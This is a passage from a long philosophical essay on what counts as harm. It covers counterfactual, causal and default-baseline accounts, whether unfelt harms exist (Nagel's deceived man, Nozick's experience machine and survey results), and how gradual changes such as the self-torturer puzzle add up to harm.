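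That leaves out the most obvious thing about the heart attack, that it killed him. To account for this, Hanna borrows an idea from Neil Feit's *Plural Harm* (2015), that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same instant and each bullet is enough to kill him. Removing either shot would not have saved him, but removing both would have. Hanna suggests that an event is pro tanto harmful if it belongs to a group of events that together deprive someone of a good.

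For Carla, this gets the size of the harm right, since the arcade and the rival's plan together leave her 10 points worse off. It is less good at identifying who harmed her. Hanna groups the events involving the cannonball with the heart attack, and by that reasoning the rival's plan belongs with the arcade, although the rival never took a coin from her. Hanna says, however, that a good account of plural harm must not include too many events, and thinks Feit's does well in this respect.

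Alastair Norcross devised a harder case. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach, flies into a rage and chokes a philosopher. Without his anger management classes, Knight would have dismembered him. The choking therefore benefits the philosopher on the counterfactual account and, Hanna reports, on Feit's account too. Hanna proposes a separate rule for free acts: we should compare the act with the closest possible world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of that type. The agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. Knight's was to hurt the philosopher, who would have been fine if Knight had not tried to hurt him, so the choking counts as a harm under this rule.

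The rule depends on the assumption that people who act freely could have acted otherwise, which Hanna believes but does not defend. It also depends on what the agent would have done with a different intention. Immerman imagines a Knight who falsely believes that beating people with a baseball bat makes them better. If the Knight had not wanted to hurt the philosopher, he would have beaten him with the bat to help him, which would have been worse than the choking. Under Hanna's rule, the choking is then harmless again.

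### The baseline of doing nothing

Immerman's solution is to change the baseline, so that one person's action harms another if and only if it leaves the second person worse off than if the first had done nothing to them. On this view, Knight harmed the philosopher because the philosopher would have been better off left alone, regardless of what else Knight might have done.

He argues for this baseline with three requirements. A good baseline holds external factors constant, as researchers do when they compare treated and untreated patients. It replaces the event with something neutral, because almost any event looks good compared with dismemberment. It also keeps harm separate from obligation, which counts against using the moral minimum (doing what one is obliged to do and no more) as the baseline. Suppose a father throws a rock at a dog because nothing else will stop it attacking his toddler.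 He did only what he was obliged to do, so he left the dog no worse off than the moral minimum would have, but he obviously harmed it.

The new baseline correctly counts the company as harming Carla if the only alternative was a harsher arcade run by the same company, because she would have stayed at 70 had the company done nothing. But if a rival was ready to do the same, she would have fallen to 60 anyway, so on this baseline the company did not harm her. Immerman accepts the same result for a gangster who kills a politician when a rival gangster would otherwise have done it. He points out that the usual counterfactual account does no better, and suggests that we can also consider the actions as a set and ask what would have happened if none of the people involved had acted. Carla would then have been 10 points better off. He leaves open whether each action in a harmful set is itself harmful,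 and how to divide the harm between them.

That gap matters more for slow influences than for murders, because a habit-forming product often has a competitor, while few murder victims have a second killer waiting. If every supplier can say that another would have taken its place, we will miss harms by judging suppliers one at a time that are obvious when we consider them together.

In 2019, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg examined several repairs to the counterfactual account and concluded that preemption remains a problem even for versions designed to avoid it. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm* (2022), they proposed that harm is an adverse effect on well-being, and claimed that this account has advantages over both the counterfactual and the causal account.

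### Failing to benefit someone

Hanna answers the omission problem partly by arguing that the counterfactual account applies to events, and that simply not doing something is not obviously an event. If Tom's manager never thinks about the nursing course, there is no event to assess. If she considers it and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one where she never makes up her mind, which leaves Tom no better off.

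Batman's change of mind is different because he had already intended to give the clubs away. Hanna argues that it harms Robin slightly. The Joker's meddling harms Robin only by changing Batman's mind, so Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion partly because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they also think it is wrong.

De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, thinks Hanna's defence fails. If only events can harm, people who never think of others do less harm than people who consider helping and decide not to. A thoughtless manager would do less harm than a conscientious one who looked at the budget and said no. In another of her examples, Batman comes across Robin drowning and it doesn't occur to him to help. On Hanna's view, Batman does not harm Robin. De Villiers-Botha thinks the problems of omission and preemption have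 the same cause. Supporters of the counterfactual account present it as neutral between theories of well-being, but in her view people's judgements about harm already rely on ideas about well-being that the account excludes.

Immerman finds omissions easier. Batman left Robin no worse off than if he had done nothing to him, so Batman did not harm him. By the same reasoning, a man who adopts a dog and then ignores it for years has only failed to benefit it, because in a sense he has done nothing to it. Immerman replies that a failure to benefit can be very wrong, particularly when someone has taken on an obligation. That position is consistent, but neglect often causes damage slowly, and an engineer who listed only harms in Immerman's sense would leave it out. STPA's definition of a loss can include neglect, since a neglected animal can be an unacceptable outcome for some stakeholder whether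 or not anyone did anything to it.

### Harm measured against a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, want a definition that regulators could use to decide when an autonomous system has harmed someone. They quote Bradley's complaint that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble", and point out that none of the definitions in the philosophical literature had used causal models, which set out formally how one thing depends on another. They score each outcome between 0 and 1 for its utility, which is how good it is for the person, and add a *default utility*, d. An event harms a person if it meets the first two of these conditions, and strictly harms them if it meets all three:

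- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is lower than d.
- H2: the event, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: the outcome that would really have followed from that alternative is at least as good as the actual one.

H2 and H3 treat the alternative differently. To test for causation in H2, Beckers and colleagues change the event but can hold some other facts as they actually were. In Batman's case, they suppose that he had no heart attack and hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He then survives, so the heart attack caused his death. To test H3, they again suppose that he had no heart attack but let everything else take its course, and the cannonball kills him.

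The same method works for Carla. The rival never actually opened an arcade. If we hold that fixed and remove the company's arcade, she stays at 70, so the company's arcade caused her to be at 60 rather than 70. With a default of 0.70, it harmed her, and the harm was strict because the rival's arcade would have left her no worse off than she is. If the rival's machines would have brought her down to 58, H3 would fail. The company would still have harmed her, but it could argue that the alternative was worse.

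Whether the job harmed Tom depends on the default. Taking the job rather than the nursing course caused him to be at 0.72 rather than 0.80, so H2 and H3 hold. If the default is his starting point of 0.70, H1 fails and there is no harm, but if it is what he could have expected as a nurse, the job harmed him. For Ruth, the default makes no difference as long as the model includes only two outcomes, 0.60 with the job and 0.58 without it, because the job did not cause her to have the worse of the two. Beckers and colleagues want this kind of result so that a successful operation does not count as harming a patient merely because it brought temporary relief and not full health.

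They give no general method for choosing a default and say reasonable people can disagree about it. Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is a life without them. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a set at the start of every season, the default could include the clubs. A waiter who gets no tip has suffered a harm in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in a European country where customers don't expect to tip. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may be disagreeing about the default.

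Whether an action strictly harms someone also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. The manufacturer allowed for two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and can say that the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and he would have avoided both the fence and the vehicle. If the model includes that third option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

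So the definition is most useful for showing where two sides disagree. It does not settle who is right, and Beckers and colleagues do not claim that it does. Its drawback is that moral ideas easily enter through the choice of default, whereas Bradley wanted an account of harm that did not presuppose that harming is wrong. What Robin is "entitled to expect" is partly a moral question, and whoever sets the default for Tom largely decides whether he was harmed before anyone measures his well-being.

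### A baseline that moves with time

The scores for Ruth and Tom are from the end of the tenth year, but Hanna's counterfactual account is about how things go for someone on the whole, so the earlier years count too. Suppose that as a student Tom would have been poor and tired, with a score of 60 for five years, before climbing steadily to 80 over the next five. In the warehouse, his score rose steadily from 70 to 72. Over the ten years, the job gives him a total of 710 points, and nursing would have given him 650. The job has benefited him by 60 points so far, even though he is now 8 points behind. If the gap stays at 8, nursing would overtake the job after another seven and a half years, so whether the job harmed him overall depends on how long he lives.

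Identifying a gradual harm therefore requires a baseline with a value for every year. European authorities already make a similar estimate when they work out how many mussels in a polluted river would have survived if only disease had affected them.

On the temporal account, someone has to choose which earlier time to use. Unruh discusses a man whose well-being is 0, rises to 10 when he takes a pill, and settles at 1 when the effect wears off. Compared with the peak he has lost 9 points, and compared with the start he has gained 1. Unruh thinks the right comparison is usually with the time just before the person entered the harmful state, although for a man deciding whether to take the pill it is the start. Ruth's decline has no such moment. Compared with last month she has lost about a twelfth of a point, and compared with ten years ago she has lost 10. (Whether a twelfth of a point can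 be a harm is a puzzle of its own.)

The threshold for a bad state can also change. Rabenberg considers thresholds that depend on a person's stage of life, and reports Thomas Scanlon's suggestion that someone suffers a harm at a given time if she is worse off in some respect than would be normal for her then. Beckers and colleagues likewise think the default should in general vary with context, though a single number was enough for their examples.

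Immerman's rule about external factors helps us decide what should move the baseline. Ruth's arthritis would have progressed with or without the job, so the baseline should fall as the arthritis progresses. The event's own effects should not move the baseline. Immerman says that if a treatment gives a patient a second illness, we should compare him with how he would be with neither the treatment nor that illness.

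Using people's expectations to set the default requires the same care. After ten years, Carla's family may think that 60 is normal for her, and she may agree. If they set the default at 60, H1 fails and the arcade did her no harm. But they expect 60 only because of what the arcade did to her. If they had written down a default of 70 before it opened, the loss would still count.

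## Can a person be harmed without ever knowing it?

The scores for Ruth, Tom and Carla left open what can lower a person's well-being in the first place. If only changes in experience can lower it, some apparent harms are not harms at all, whichever baseline we choose. A person can be unaware of a harm, or not see it as one, in three ways:

- The event never touches the person's experience. A man's friends mock him behind his back, but they are always polite to his face and he never notices anything.
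- The event changes the person's experience, but the person does not recognise a loss. A factory worker's hearing fades over twenty years because of the noise. He finds conversation tiring, goes out less, and assumes that this is what getting older is like.
- The person recognises the change and approves of it. A woman who used to care a great deal about politics knows that she no longer does, and she is glad.

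Deciding whether harm has to be felt can settle only the first two cases. The woman's case also depends on whether approving of a change can stop it from being a harm, which is a separate question for later.

### The experience requirement

A common reaction to the man with the two-faced friends is that what he doesn't know can't hurt him. Philosophers call the precise version of this idea the experience requirement. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, states it as the claim that no event is good or bad for someone unless their experience would have been different without it. An event can meet this requirement without the person knowing about it. For example, a faulty boiler that gives a tenant headaches affects her experience even if she never suspects the boiler.

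The idea goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because we and our death never exist at the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death*, he thought that something is bad for a person only if it makes that person suffer. Epicureans have variously held that an event harms us only if we experience it, only if we can experience it, or only if we experience it as bad. The last requirement is much stricter than Heathwood's. The factory worker meets Heathwood's requirement because his evenings feel different from how they would have felt with good hearing, but he does not experience the damage as something bad.

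In 1992, Shelly Kagan made the case for the requirement by asking how something could benefit a person if it never "touches" her. In 1994, he described one of the best-known examples used against it.

### Betrayal, deceit and the experience machine

Thomas Nagel described in 1970 a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. If people can be harmed only by what they experience, none of this is a misfortune for him as long as he never suffers as a result. Many philosophers think this conclusion cannot be right.

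Kagan developed Nagel's example into the case of the deceived businessman. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) quotes Fred Feldman's version, in which the man is happy because he believes that his career is going well, his community respects him and his family loves him. In fact, his colleagues hold him in contempt, his wife is unfaithful and his children hate him. If the experience requirement is true and he never finds out, he is just as well off as a man whose life feels exactly the same but whose family does love him.

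In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floats in a tank. In his 1989 version she can choose a lifetime of such experiences in advance, and once inside she forgets that she chose them. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he thought this showed that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

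### What the theories of well-being imply

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it, where "pain" includes every unpleasant experience. If the deception never changes how the businessman's life feels, they must conclude that it does not harm him.

On desire theories, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. In the standard version, what she wants has to happen, but she doesn't have to find out. The businessman wants a faithful wife and does not have one, so he is worse off. But desire theorists have to limit which desires count. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, hoping he would recover, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, Parfit gets what he wanted, but it seems odd to say that Parfit's life has gone better. He suggested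 counting only desires about one's own life, which would still include the businessman's desire for a faithful wife.

Some desire theories still make well-being depend on experience, or at least on awareness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a version on which a person's well-being rises when she *believes* that she is getting what she wants, so the businessman is doing well. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester (2023) treats whether to add an epistemic requirement, one about what the person knows or believes, as among the most important choices a desire theorist has to make.

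Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. The businessman has fewer of these goods than he thinks.

| Theory | Deceived businessman | Experience machine | Factory worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No harm if his life feels the same | The best life, if it feels best | Harmed if he enjoys less |
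| Standard desire theory | Harmed, because he wants real love and respect | Worse for anyone who wants a real life, better for someone who wants only the experiences | Harmed if he wants to follow conversations |
| Objective list | Harmed, because he lacks love and true beliefs | Lacks real friends and achievements, but may still contain pleasure | Harmed if the list includes pleasure or friendship |

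People who agree that the businessman is worse off may still disagree about why. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, distinguishes theories that value certain facts from theories that value knowing them. Telling the man about his wife's affair repairs part of the harm if the harm lies in his ignorance, but if it lies in the affair itself, telling him leaves the harm in place and also makes him miserable.

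### Defending the requirement

Bramble, a hedonist, doubts that anyone can really imagine the businessman's case. He thinks no family could fake love that well for years, because love shows in countless spontaneous gestures and expressions. The man would miss some of the pleasures of being loved and would probably feel alienated, even if he never suspected why. On his view, then, the deception harms the man through his experience. Bramble similarly argues that Nozick's machine might be unable to supply the full pleasures of love and friendship, because nobody inside it loves the user.

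The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this breaks the rules of the thought experiment, since Nozick stipulated that the machine can reproduce the pleasure of loving and being loved. Bramble answers readers who insist on the stipulation by describing a machine that would give you exactly the experiences you would have had outside it. He finds that plugging in makes no difference to how well your life goes, though he accepts that not everyone will agree.

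Bramble's main argument for the requirement concerns the dead. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson had largely unhappy lives, in part because hardly anyone appreciated their work. Both later became very famous, as they would have wished, yet we don't conclude that their lives were fortunate. Bramble infers that nothing can benefit or harm us after death. But he sees no reason why someone would have to be alive for an event to benefit or harm her if it could do so without affecting her experience. He concludes that no event can benefit or harm someone without affecting her experience.

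Bramble admits that the argument is not decisive, because posthumous benefits might exist but always be small. One can also resist the step from the living to the dead. Heathwood discusses a kind of desire theory on which a frustrated desire is bad for someone only if she still has it when the event that frustrates it happens. The businessman wants his wife to be faithful while she is deceiving him, but Van Gogh wanted nothing by the time he became famous. Someone who holds this theory therefore has a reason for treating the two cases differently, and can accept unfelt harms to the living while rejecting harms to the dead.

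Another defence is that the risk of discovery influences our intuitions about these cases. A man with an unfaithful wife is usually in danger of finding out, and we can easily mistake that danger for a harm that has already happened. *The harm of death*, a philosophy handout from the University of Maryland, recommends looking back from the end of his life instead. If he died after a long and happy marriage and never learned of the affair, the danger never materialised, and the handout suggests that he was not harmed.

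It also explains why his friends might still feel sorry for him. Loving someone partly means adopting their goals, so his friends are disappointed on his behalf. The handout suggests that an impartial but benevolent stranger would feel sorry only for suffering. In its example, an astronaut named Astrid can never learn that a statue of her late husband no longer exists. Her friends may be sad about the statue, but rebuilding it would surely not do Astrid any good.

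Defenders can add that the businessman's wife and colleagues wrong him without harming him, and that the nurse who reads a patient's file out of curiosity does the same to the patient. Ernest Partridge similarly thought that we can wrong the dead but not harm them. Heathwood lists several things that could make an act wrong without harm, such as breaking a promise or violating a right. Some moral theories rule out this reply, because they imply that the only way to wrong people is to harm them.

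The reply explains our anger at the wife well, but it doesn't help with losses for which nobody is to blame. Imagine a botanist who spends forty years on a book about mosses, leaves the only copy in an archive and retires abroad. A flood destroys the archive, and she never hears about it. If the flood made her life go worse, the reason can't be that somebody wronged her. It also can't be that she might have found out, if there was no danger of that. Reactions to her case are therefore better evidence about unfelt harm than reactions to adultery. They are also likely to be weaker, which gives some support to the defenders.

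Philosophers still disagree about this. In *Ignorance and the Harm of Death*, Hofweber (2026) thinks the Epicurean is "too internalistic about harm." He finds it plausible that other people's actions can harm us without our ever finding out, but grants that this is not completely clear.

### Would people plug in?

Nozick relied on a prediction about what people would choose, and later researchers tested it. In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, 84 per cent of those who read the original scenario did not want to plug in. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71 per cent preferred reality. But about a third of the people who refused in Weijers's study gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as that the machine might break down. Professional philosophers do no better, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports these results. In a 2018 study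 by Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople showed such failures of imagination.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (de Brigard, 2010), asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now return to their real lives. One group was told nothing about those lives. Another was told that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the percentages, and Weijers (2018) gives the group sizes in *Experience Machine Experiments*.

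Weijers also tried to remove the bias towards keeping the life one has. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, participants in one version of his 2014 study were asked which life would be best for a stranger called Boris. In 2018 he presented two surveys in which American adults said what would be best for themselves. In one, they would leave their family and friends behind. In the other, their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be reached.

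| Scenario | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original (2014) | 79 | 16% |
| Already in a machine, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| Already in a machine, really a prisoner | 24 | 87% |
| Already in a machine, really a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Choosing for Boris | 82 | 54.5% |
| Choosing for oneself (2018) | 140 | 42% |
| Choosing for oneself, family and friends already in machines | 101 | 68% |

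De Brigard proposes that people are reluctant to enter the machine, and many are reluctant to leave it, because of status quo bias, the tendency to overvalue what one already has. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he names risk aversion as another possible influence. Both explanations undermine Nozick's argument, which works only if the best explanation for people's refusal is that they value reality for its own sake. Weijers puts the difference in responses between the original scenario and the Boris version at 40 percentage points. He attributes 12 of them to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing irrelevant details.

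De Brigard's results support hedonism less than they appear to. His groups were small, and the 54 per cent who chose reality were 13 students out of 24. Hawkins also points out that the students were choosing whether to keep an ordinary life with good and bad in it, not the best possible experiences. Their reluctance to leave therefore suggests at most that life in a machine isn't terrible, which many critics of hedonism would accept. Some may also have wanted to stay because leaving would probably have meant losing everyone they knew.

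In Weijers's first survey from 2018, the experience machine offered a "vastly more enjoyable and varied" life, yet 58 per cent of respondents said it would be best for them to stay out. In his second survey, staying out was lonelier than in the first, so a hedonist would expect more people to plug in. The second survey therefore does not show that people care little about reality.

Hawkins thinks the main problem is asking people to choose at all. She would refuse the machine herself because she would want to know what happened to the people she loves, whether or not knowing was good for her. She prefers a comparison adapted from Roger Crisp. Molly lives a long and happy life in the real world. Scientists put her twin, Polly, into a machine just after birth, and it gives Polly exactly the same experiences as Molly until she dies. We only have to say whether Molly's life was better, and nobody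 has to give anything up, so status quo bias can't affect the answer. Bramble has no clear intuition about this kind of case, partly because he is tempted to think that two identical streams of experience would belong to one person.

The deceived businessman doesn't face a choice either. The experiments therefore weaken Nozick's argument much more than Nagel's, and Nagel's case is the one that resembles ordinary life. Whether the businessman is harmed still depends on which theory of well-being is right.

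### Losses that people feel but do not recognise

The factory worker's case does not depend on that dispute. He would enjoy dinners more with good hearing, so the noise has affected his experience, which satisfies the experience requirement. Hedonists can say that the noise harmed him, although he has never thought that he lost anything.

Hedonists can accept that a person may be harmed without knowing it, because they may count missing pleasure as well as pain. Epicurus counted only suffering, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nothing in hedonism requires this. The University of Maryland handout, which denies that undiscovered adultery is a harm, gives the example of a lawyer who cheats someone out of a legacy. The victim never knew about the will and never feels the lack of the money. He is still harmed, because he missed many things he would have enjoyed. Tom's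 warehouse job is similar if the 8 points he is missing are enjoyment he would have had as a nurse.

A person can also fail to notice something unpleasant while it is happening. Bramble quotes Daniel Haybron's example of living with a refrigerator that whines because of a bad bearing. After a while you stop hearing it. Then the compressor switches off, and you notice that you have a headache and realise how obnoxious the noise was. Haybron thinks the noise had been spoiling your experience all along, and that you might not have realised this even if you had asked yourself whether you were enjoying the day.

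Bramble can accept Haybron's description because he thinks an experience is unpleasant simply because of how it feels, but not every hedonist can. Others think an experience is unpleasant only if the person dislikes it or wants it to stop, and it is unclear whether someone can dislike a noise she doesn't know she is hearing. They could still count the headache and any pleasure the noise prevented.

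Bramble's theory also covers another kind of slow loss. He argues that repeating a pleasure does not in itself make a life go better unless something about how it feels is new. Repeated pleasures can still help indirectly, for example by relaxing us. Imagine a retired teacher who used to garden, read novels and argue with her friends, and who now watches the same kind of video every evening. She may be as cheerful each day as she was before. She has lost nothing if we add up her pleasures by the hour, but on Bramble's theory she is worse off because she is missing new kinds of pleasure. Many hedonists would reject this, since a familiar cup of coffee does seem worth something each morning.

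One can also accept the experience requirement without being a hedonist. *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* (2019) argues that experience can be valuable in ways other than being pleasant. If so, the teacher might be worse off because her evenings have become less interesting, even if they are just as pleasant.

On a hedonist view, someone who gradually drops a demanding commitment and enjoys life more without it has not been harmed overall. To call the change a harm, we need a desire theory, an objective list theory or a non-hedonist account of what makes experience valuable.

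In practice, though, losses like the factory worker's are hard to find. His experience is different from what it would have been, so there is something to notice, but he is badly placed to notice it. Unlike the person with the refrigerator, who finds out when the compressor stops, he may not find out until someone tests his hearing.

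## At what point does a gradual change become a harm?

Suppose a hearing test finally shows the factory worker how much hearing he has lost. Nobody could tell him which day did the damage, because no single shift made a difference he could hear. Yet about five thousand shifts together left him struggling to follow a conversation. It is hard to see how they harmed him together if none of them harmed him individually. But if each one harmed him a little, then a harm can be too small for anyone to feel.

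### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990) turned this problem into a puzzle about rational choice in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man agrees to wear a portable medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from each setting to the next that he can't feel the difference. At the start of each week he may try out and compare different settings, and then the dial goes back to where it was. He can then leave it there or move it up one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never move it down.

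In the first week he compares 0 with 1, feels no difference and takes the money. In the second week he does the same with 1 and 2. By the time he reaches 500 he is in pain, but 501 feels no worse than 500 and pays another $10,000. If he carries on, he reaches 1,000 after about 19 years. He then has $10 million but is in agony, and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

His preferences therefore run in a circle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. At every setting, he would rather be at another. He also can't find a first setting that is clearly a mistake, so he has no obvious place to stop. Quinn concluded that the usual theories of rational choice need revising, and that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it even when one more step looks attractive.

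White (2017) compares the puzzle to eating doughnuts. A doughnut today brings a definite pleasure and negligible harm. The same is true tomorrow, but the effects of eating one every day for years may outweigh the pleasure. A slow loss often comes with a small reward at each step, such as a day's wages or an easy evening, so the person has a reason to continue and no obvious reason to stop.

### The harmless torturers

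Derek Parfit described a version with many agents in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers inflicted severe pain on a different victim. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up the instruments attached to all thousand victims by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

The New Statesman compares this to walking across a lawn, where one more pair of feet makes no visible difference. *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"* (Sanchez, 2014) applies the thought experiment to how people treat one another.

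The self-torturer takes every step himself and gets paid for it, while the torturers take one step each and somebody else suffers. Real cases often combine the two. Carla, who lost money in the arcade, chose each visit, but the company, a bank that raised her overdraft and a friend who lent her cash may each have contributed a little to her losses.

Parfit at first thought that we should sometimes judge people by the effects of what they do together. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote "I now believe that the mistake was mine" and argued that we never need to appeal to joint effects. If he is right, we have to explain what is wrong with a torturer's act by looking at the act alone.

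One explanation is that each torturer harms his victims imperceptibly. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds this plausible for some kinds of damage but not for pain. If well-being includes more than experience, it might fall by an amount too small to notice. But pain is bad because of how it feels, and he doubts that it makes sense to speak of a pain getting worse without feeling worse.

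The factory worker's case is easier for a theory that values his ability to hear for its own sake, because each shift can then take away a little of something valuable, whether or not he feels it. The puzzle is hardest for those who accept the experience requirement, since on their view a shift that did not change his experience cannot have harmed him.

### Must some steps make a difference?

Kagan argues that the torturers' case is impossible. He simplifies it to one victim and a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim says he is not in pain when every switch is off, and says he is in pain when every switch is on. If each state felt exactly like the one before, he would have to give the same answer every time, and would still say he was not in pain with all 1,000 switches on. So at least one switch must change how he feels.

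The change could be very small. The victim might hesitate for the first time before saying "no", or report mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 rather than 10. Kagan accepts that someone comparing neighbouring states might miss the change, so he suggests comparing each with a third state. States 66 and 67 may seem identical side by side, but 66 may feel like state 0 while 67 does not.

*Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy, 1997) had already argued that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken, and applied the same answer to the moral puzzles about groups. Kagan credits Arntzenius and McCarthy with an idea similar to his own. If they are right, the self-torturer needs to stop assuming that a difference he can't detect in one comparison is no difference at all, and he can do this without a new theory of rationality.

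Arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If the agony at 1,000 outweighs $10 million, the average step causes more than $10,000 worth of pain, so some steps must be bad bargains, even if the man can't tell which. The early steps may still be worth taking, because the current is faint and the first $10,000 probably helps him more than the last.

The same reasoning applies if each torturer gains something from his act, as Julia Nefsky has imagined. In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Richard Chappell asks whether the gain outweighs the extra pain. If it does, repeating the trade a thousand times is worthwhile too, and if it doesn't, each torturer already has a reason to refuse. But this argument assumes that the badness of the whole is the sum of the badness of the steps, which some of Quinn's defenders deny.

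Nefsky replied to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). She objected that "in pain" has no sharp boundary, so a victim who must answer yes or no has to switch answers at some setting. He might switch at 412 today and at 430 tomorrow, though neither setting feels any different from the ones next to it. His answer may change only because he has to apply a vague word to a borderline case.

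Gunnemyr (2024) thinks Nefsky exposes flaws in Kagan's argument without refuting it. Gunnemyr objects instead that the argument may show that thresholds exist, but not that anyone can perceive them. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing a threshold may do no harm that matters. Gunnemyr also doubts that a suitable third state is always available for comparison.

In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell replies to Nefsky that such harms are graded. There may be no precise point at which discomfort becomes pain, but we don't need one, because slightly more discomfort is slightly worse. This seems right for most slow damage to the body, but it helps less with a loss that has no obvious scale, such as the loss of a conviction.

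### Calculating the expected harm of one step

Some slow processes do little damage until they reach a threshold. Kagan gives the example of a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. The fish population can recover as long as people take only a few too many, but at some unknown point catching one more leaves too few to breed, and the population crashes.

We can calculate the expected harm of a single step. Suppose Carla will visit the arcade 1,000 times and her 10-point loss comes all at once, on the visit after which she can't pay her rent. She doesn't know which visit that will be. Each visit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the trigger, so its expected harm is 10 × 1/1,000, or 0.01 points. If she gets 0.004 points of fun from a visit, its expected value is 0.004 − 0.01 = −0.006 points. She should therefore stay at home, even though any given visit will almost certainly do her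 no harm.

If *n* similar steps bring a total benefit *g* and a total harm *B*, the expected value of each step is (*g* − *B*)/*n*. This is negative whenever the harm is greater than the benefit. By this calculation, a single step is a bad idea exactly when the whole series is, which the self-torturer could not see.

The calculation assumes that there is one trigger or several smaller ones, that every step is equally likely to be the trigger, and that a small chance of a large loss is equivalent to a small certain loss.

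Budolfson (2018) argues against using expected consequences in this way. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Budolfson's point is that buffers, such as spare stock in a supply chain, may make us confident we are far from a threshold. If Carla had $20,000 in savings and never lost more than $50 in an evening, she would know that tonight's visit wouldn't leave her unable to pay the rent.

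That is a good reason not to worry about one visit, but a poor one if she plans to return, because each visit uses up some of the buffer. Kagan makes a related correction to his own account. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. If 67 customers buy one chicken each, he orders two crates, as he would have with 66. Even the fiftieth customer, whose purchase set off the second order, made no difference, because the next customer would have set it off instead. A purchase makes a difference only if the final total is an exact multiple of 25. A customer who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

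Skipping a visit may not even give Carla that chance of making a difference. If she is certain to make 1,500 visits and the trigger is among the first 1,000, skipping one only delays the loss. Each visit therefore has an expected harm of zero, even though she loses 10 points from all the visits together. This is the preemption problem again, within one person's life, and it is a good reason to sometimes consider more than one step at a time.

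### Judging the whole course

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman start from projects that have no definite moment of completion. Their main example is writing a book, where it is vague how good the book has to be and how long the writer may take. She can take today off without failing, and the same is true of tomorrow, but if she takes every day off there will be no book. To finish it she has to work on enough days, though there may be no particular day on which she must work.

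They treat the self-torturer's wish to avoid serious pain as a project of this kind. Taking $10,000 for one more setting could be reasonable if that were the only choice he ever faced, but it doesn't follow that he may make the same choice a thousand times. He has to stop somewhere sensible, even if stopping one setting earlier or later would have been just as sensible.

In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell doubts that people have vague goals. He finds it odd that a writer would aim for a vague "good enough". He thinks our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, so we can still weigh benefits against drawbacks in the usual way.

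In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman may only have rediscovered the sorites, an ancient paradox in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing every grain does. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer doesn't depend on this paradox. Elson thinks their argument for this fails for the self-torturer and wouldn't apply to most vague projects anyway.

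Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, takes a position between them. He is willing to grant that moving up always satisfies the man's preferences best, but denies that the man always ought to move up.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the self-torturer is worse off at 1,000 than at 0, and they disagree mainly about the steps between. Similarly, a doctor can conclude that twenty years of noise harmed the factory worker without identifying the shift that did it. But anyone judging a whole course must still decide where it begins and ends. If the worker changed employers after ten years, the twenty years can be judged as one course or as two, and each employer may say that its share was too small to matter.

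### Setting a threshold

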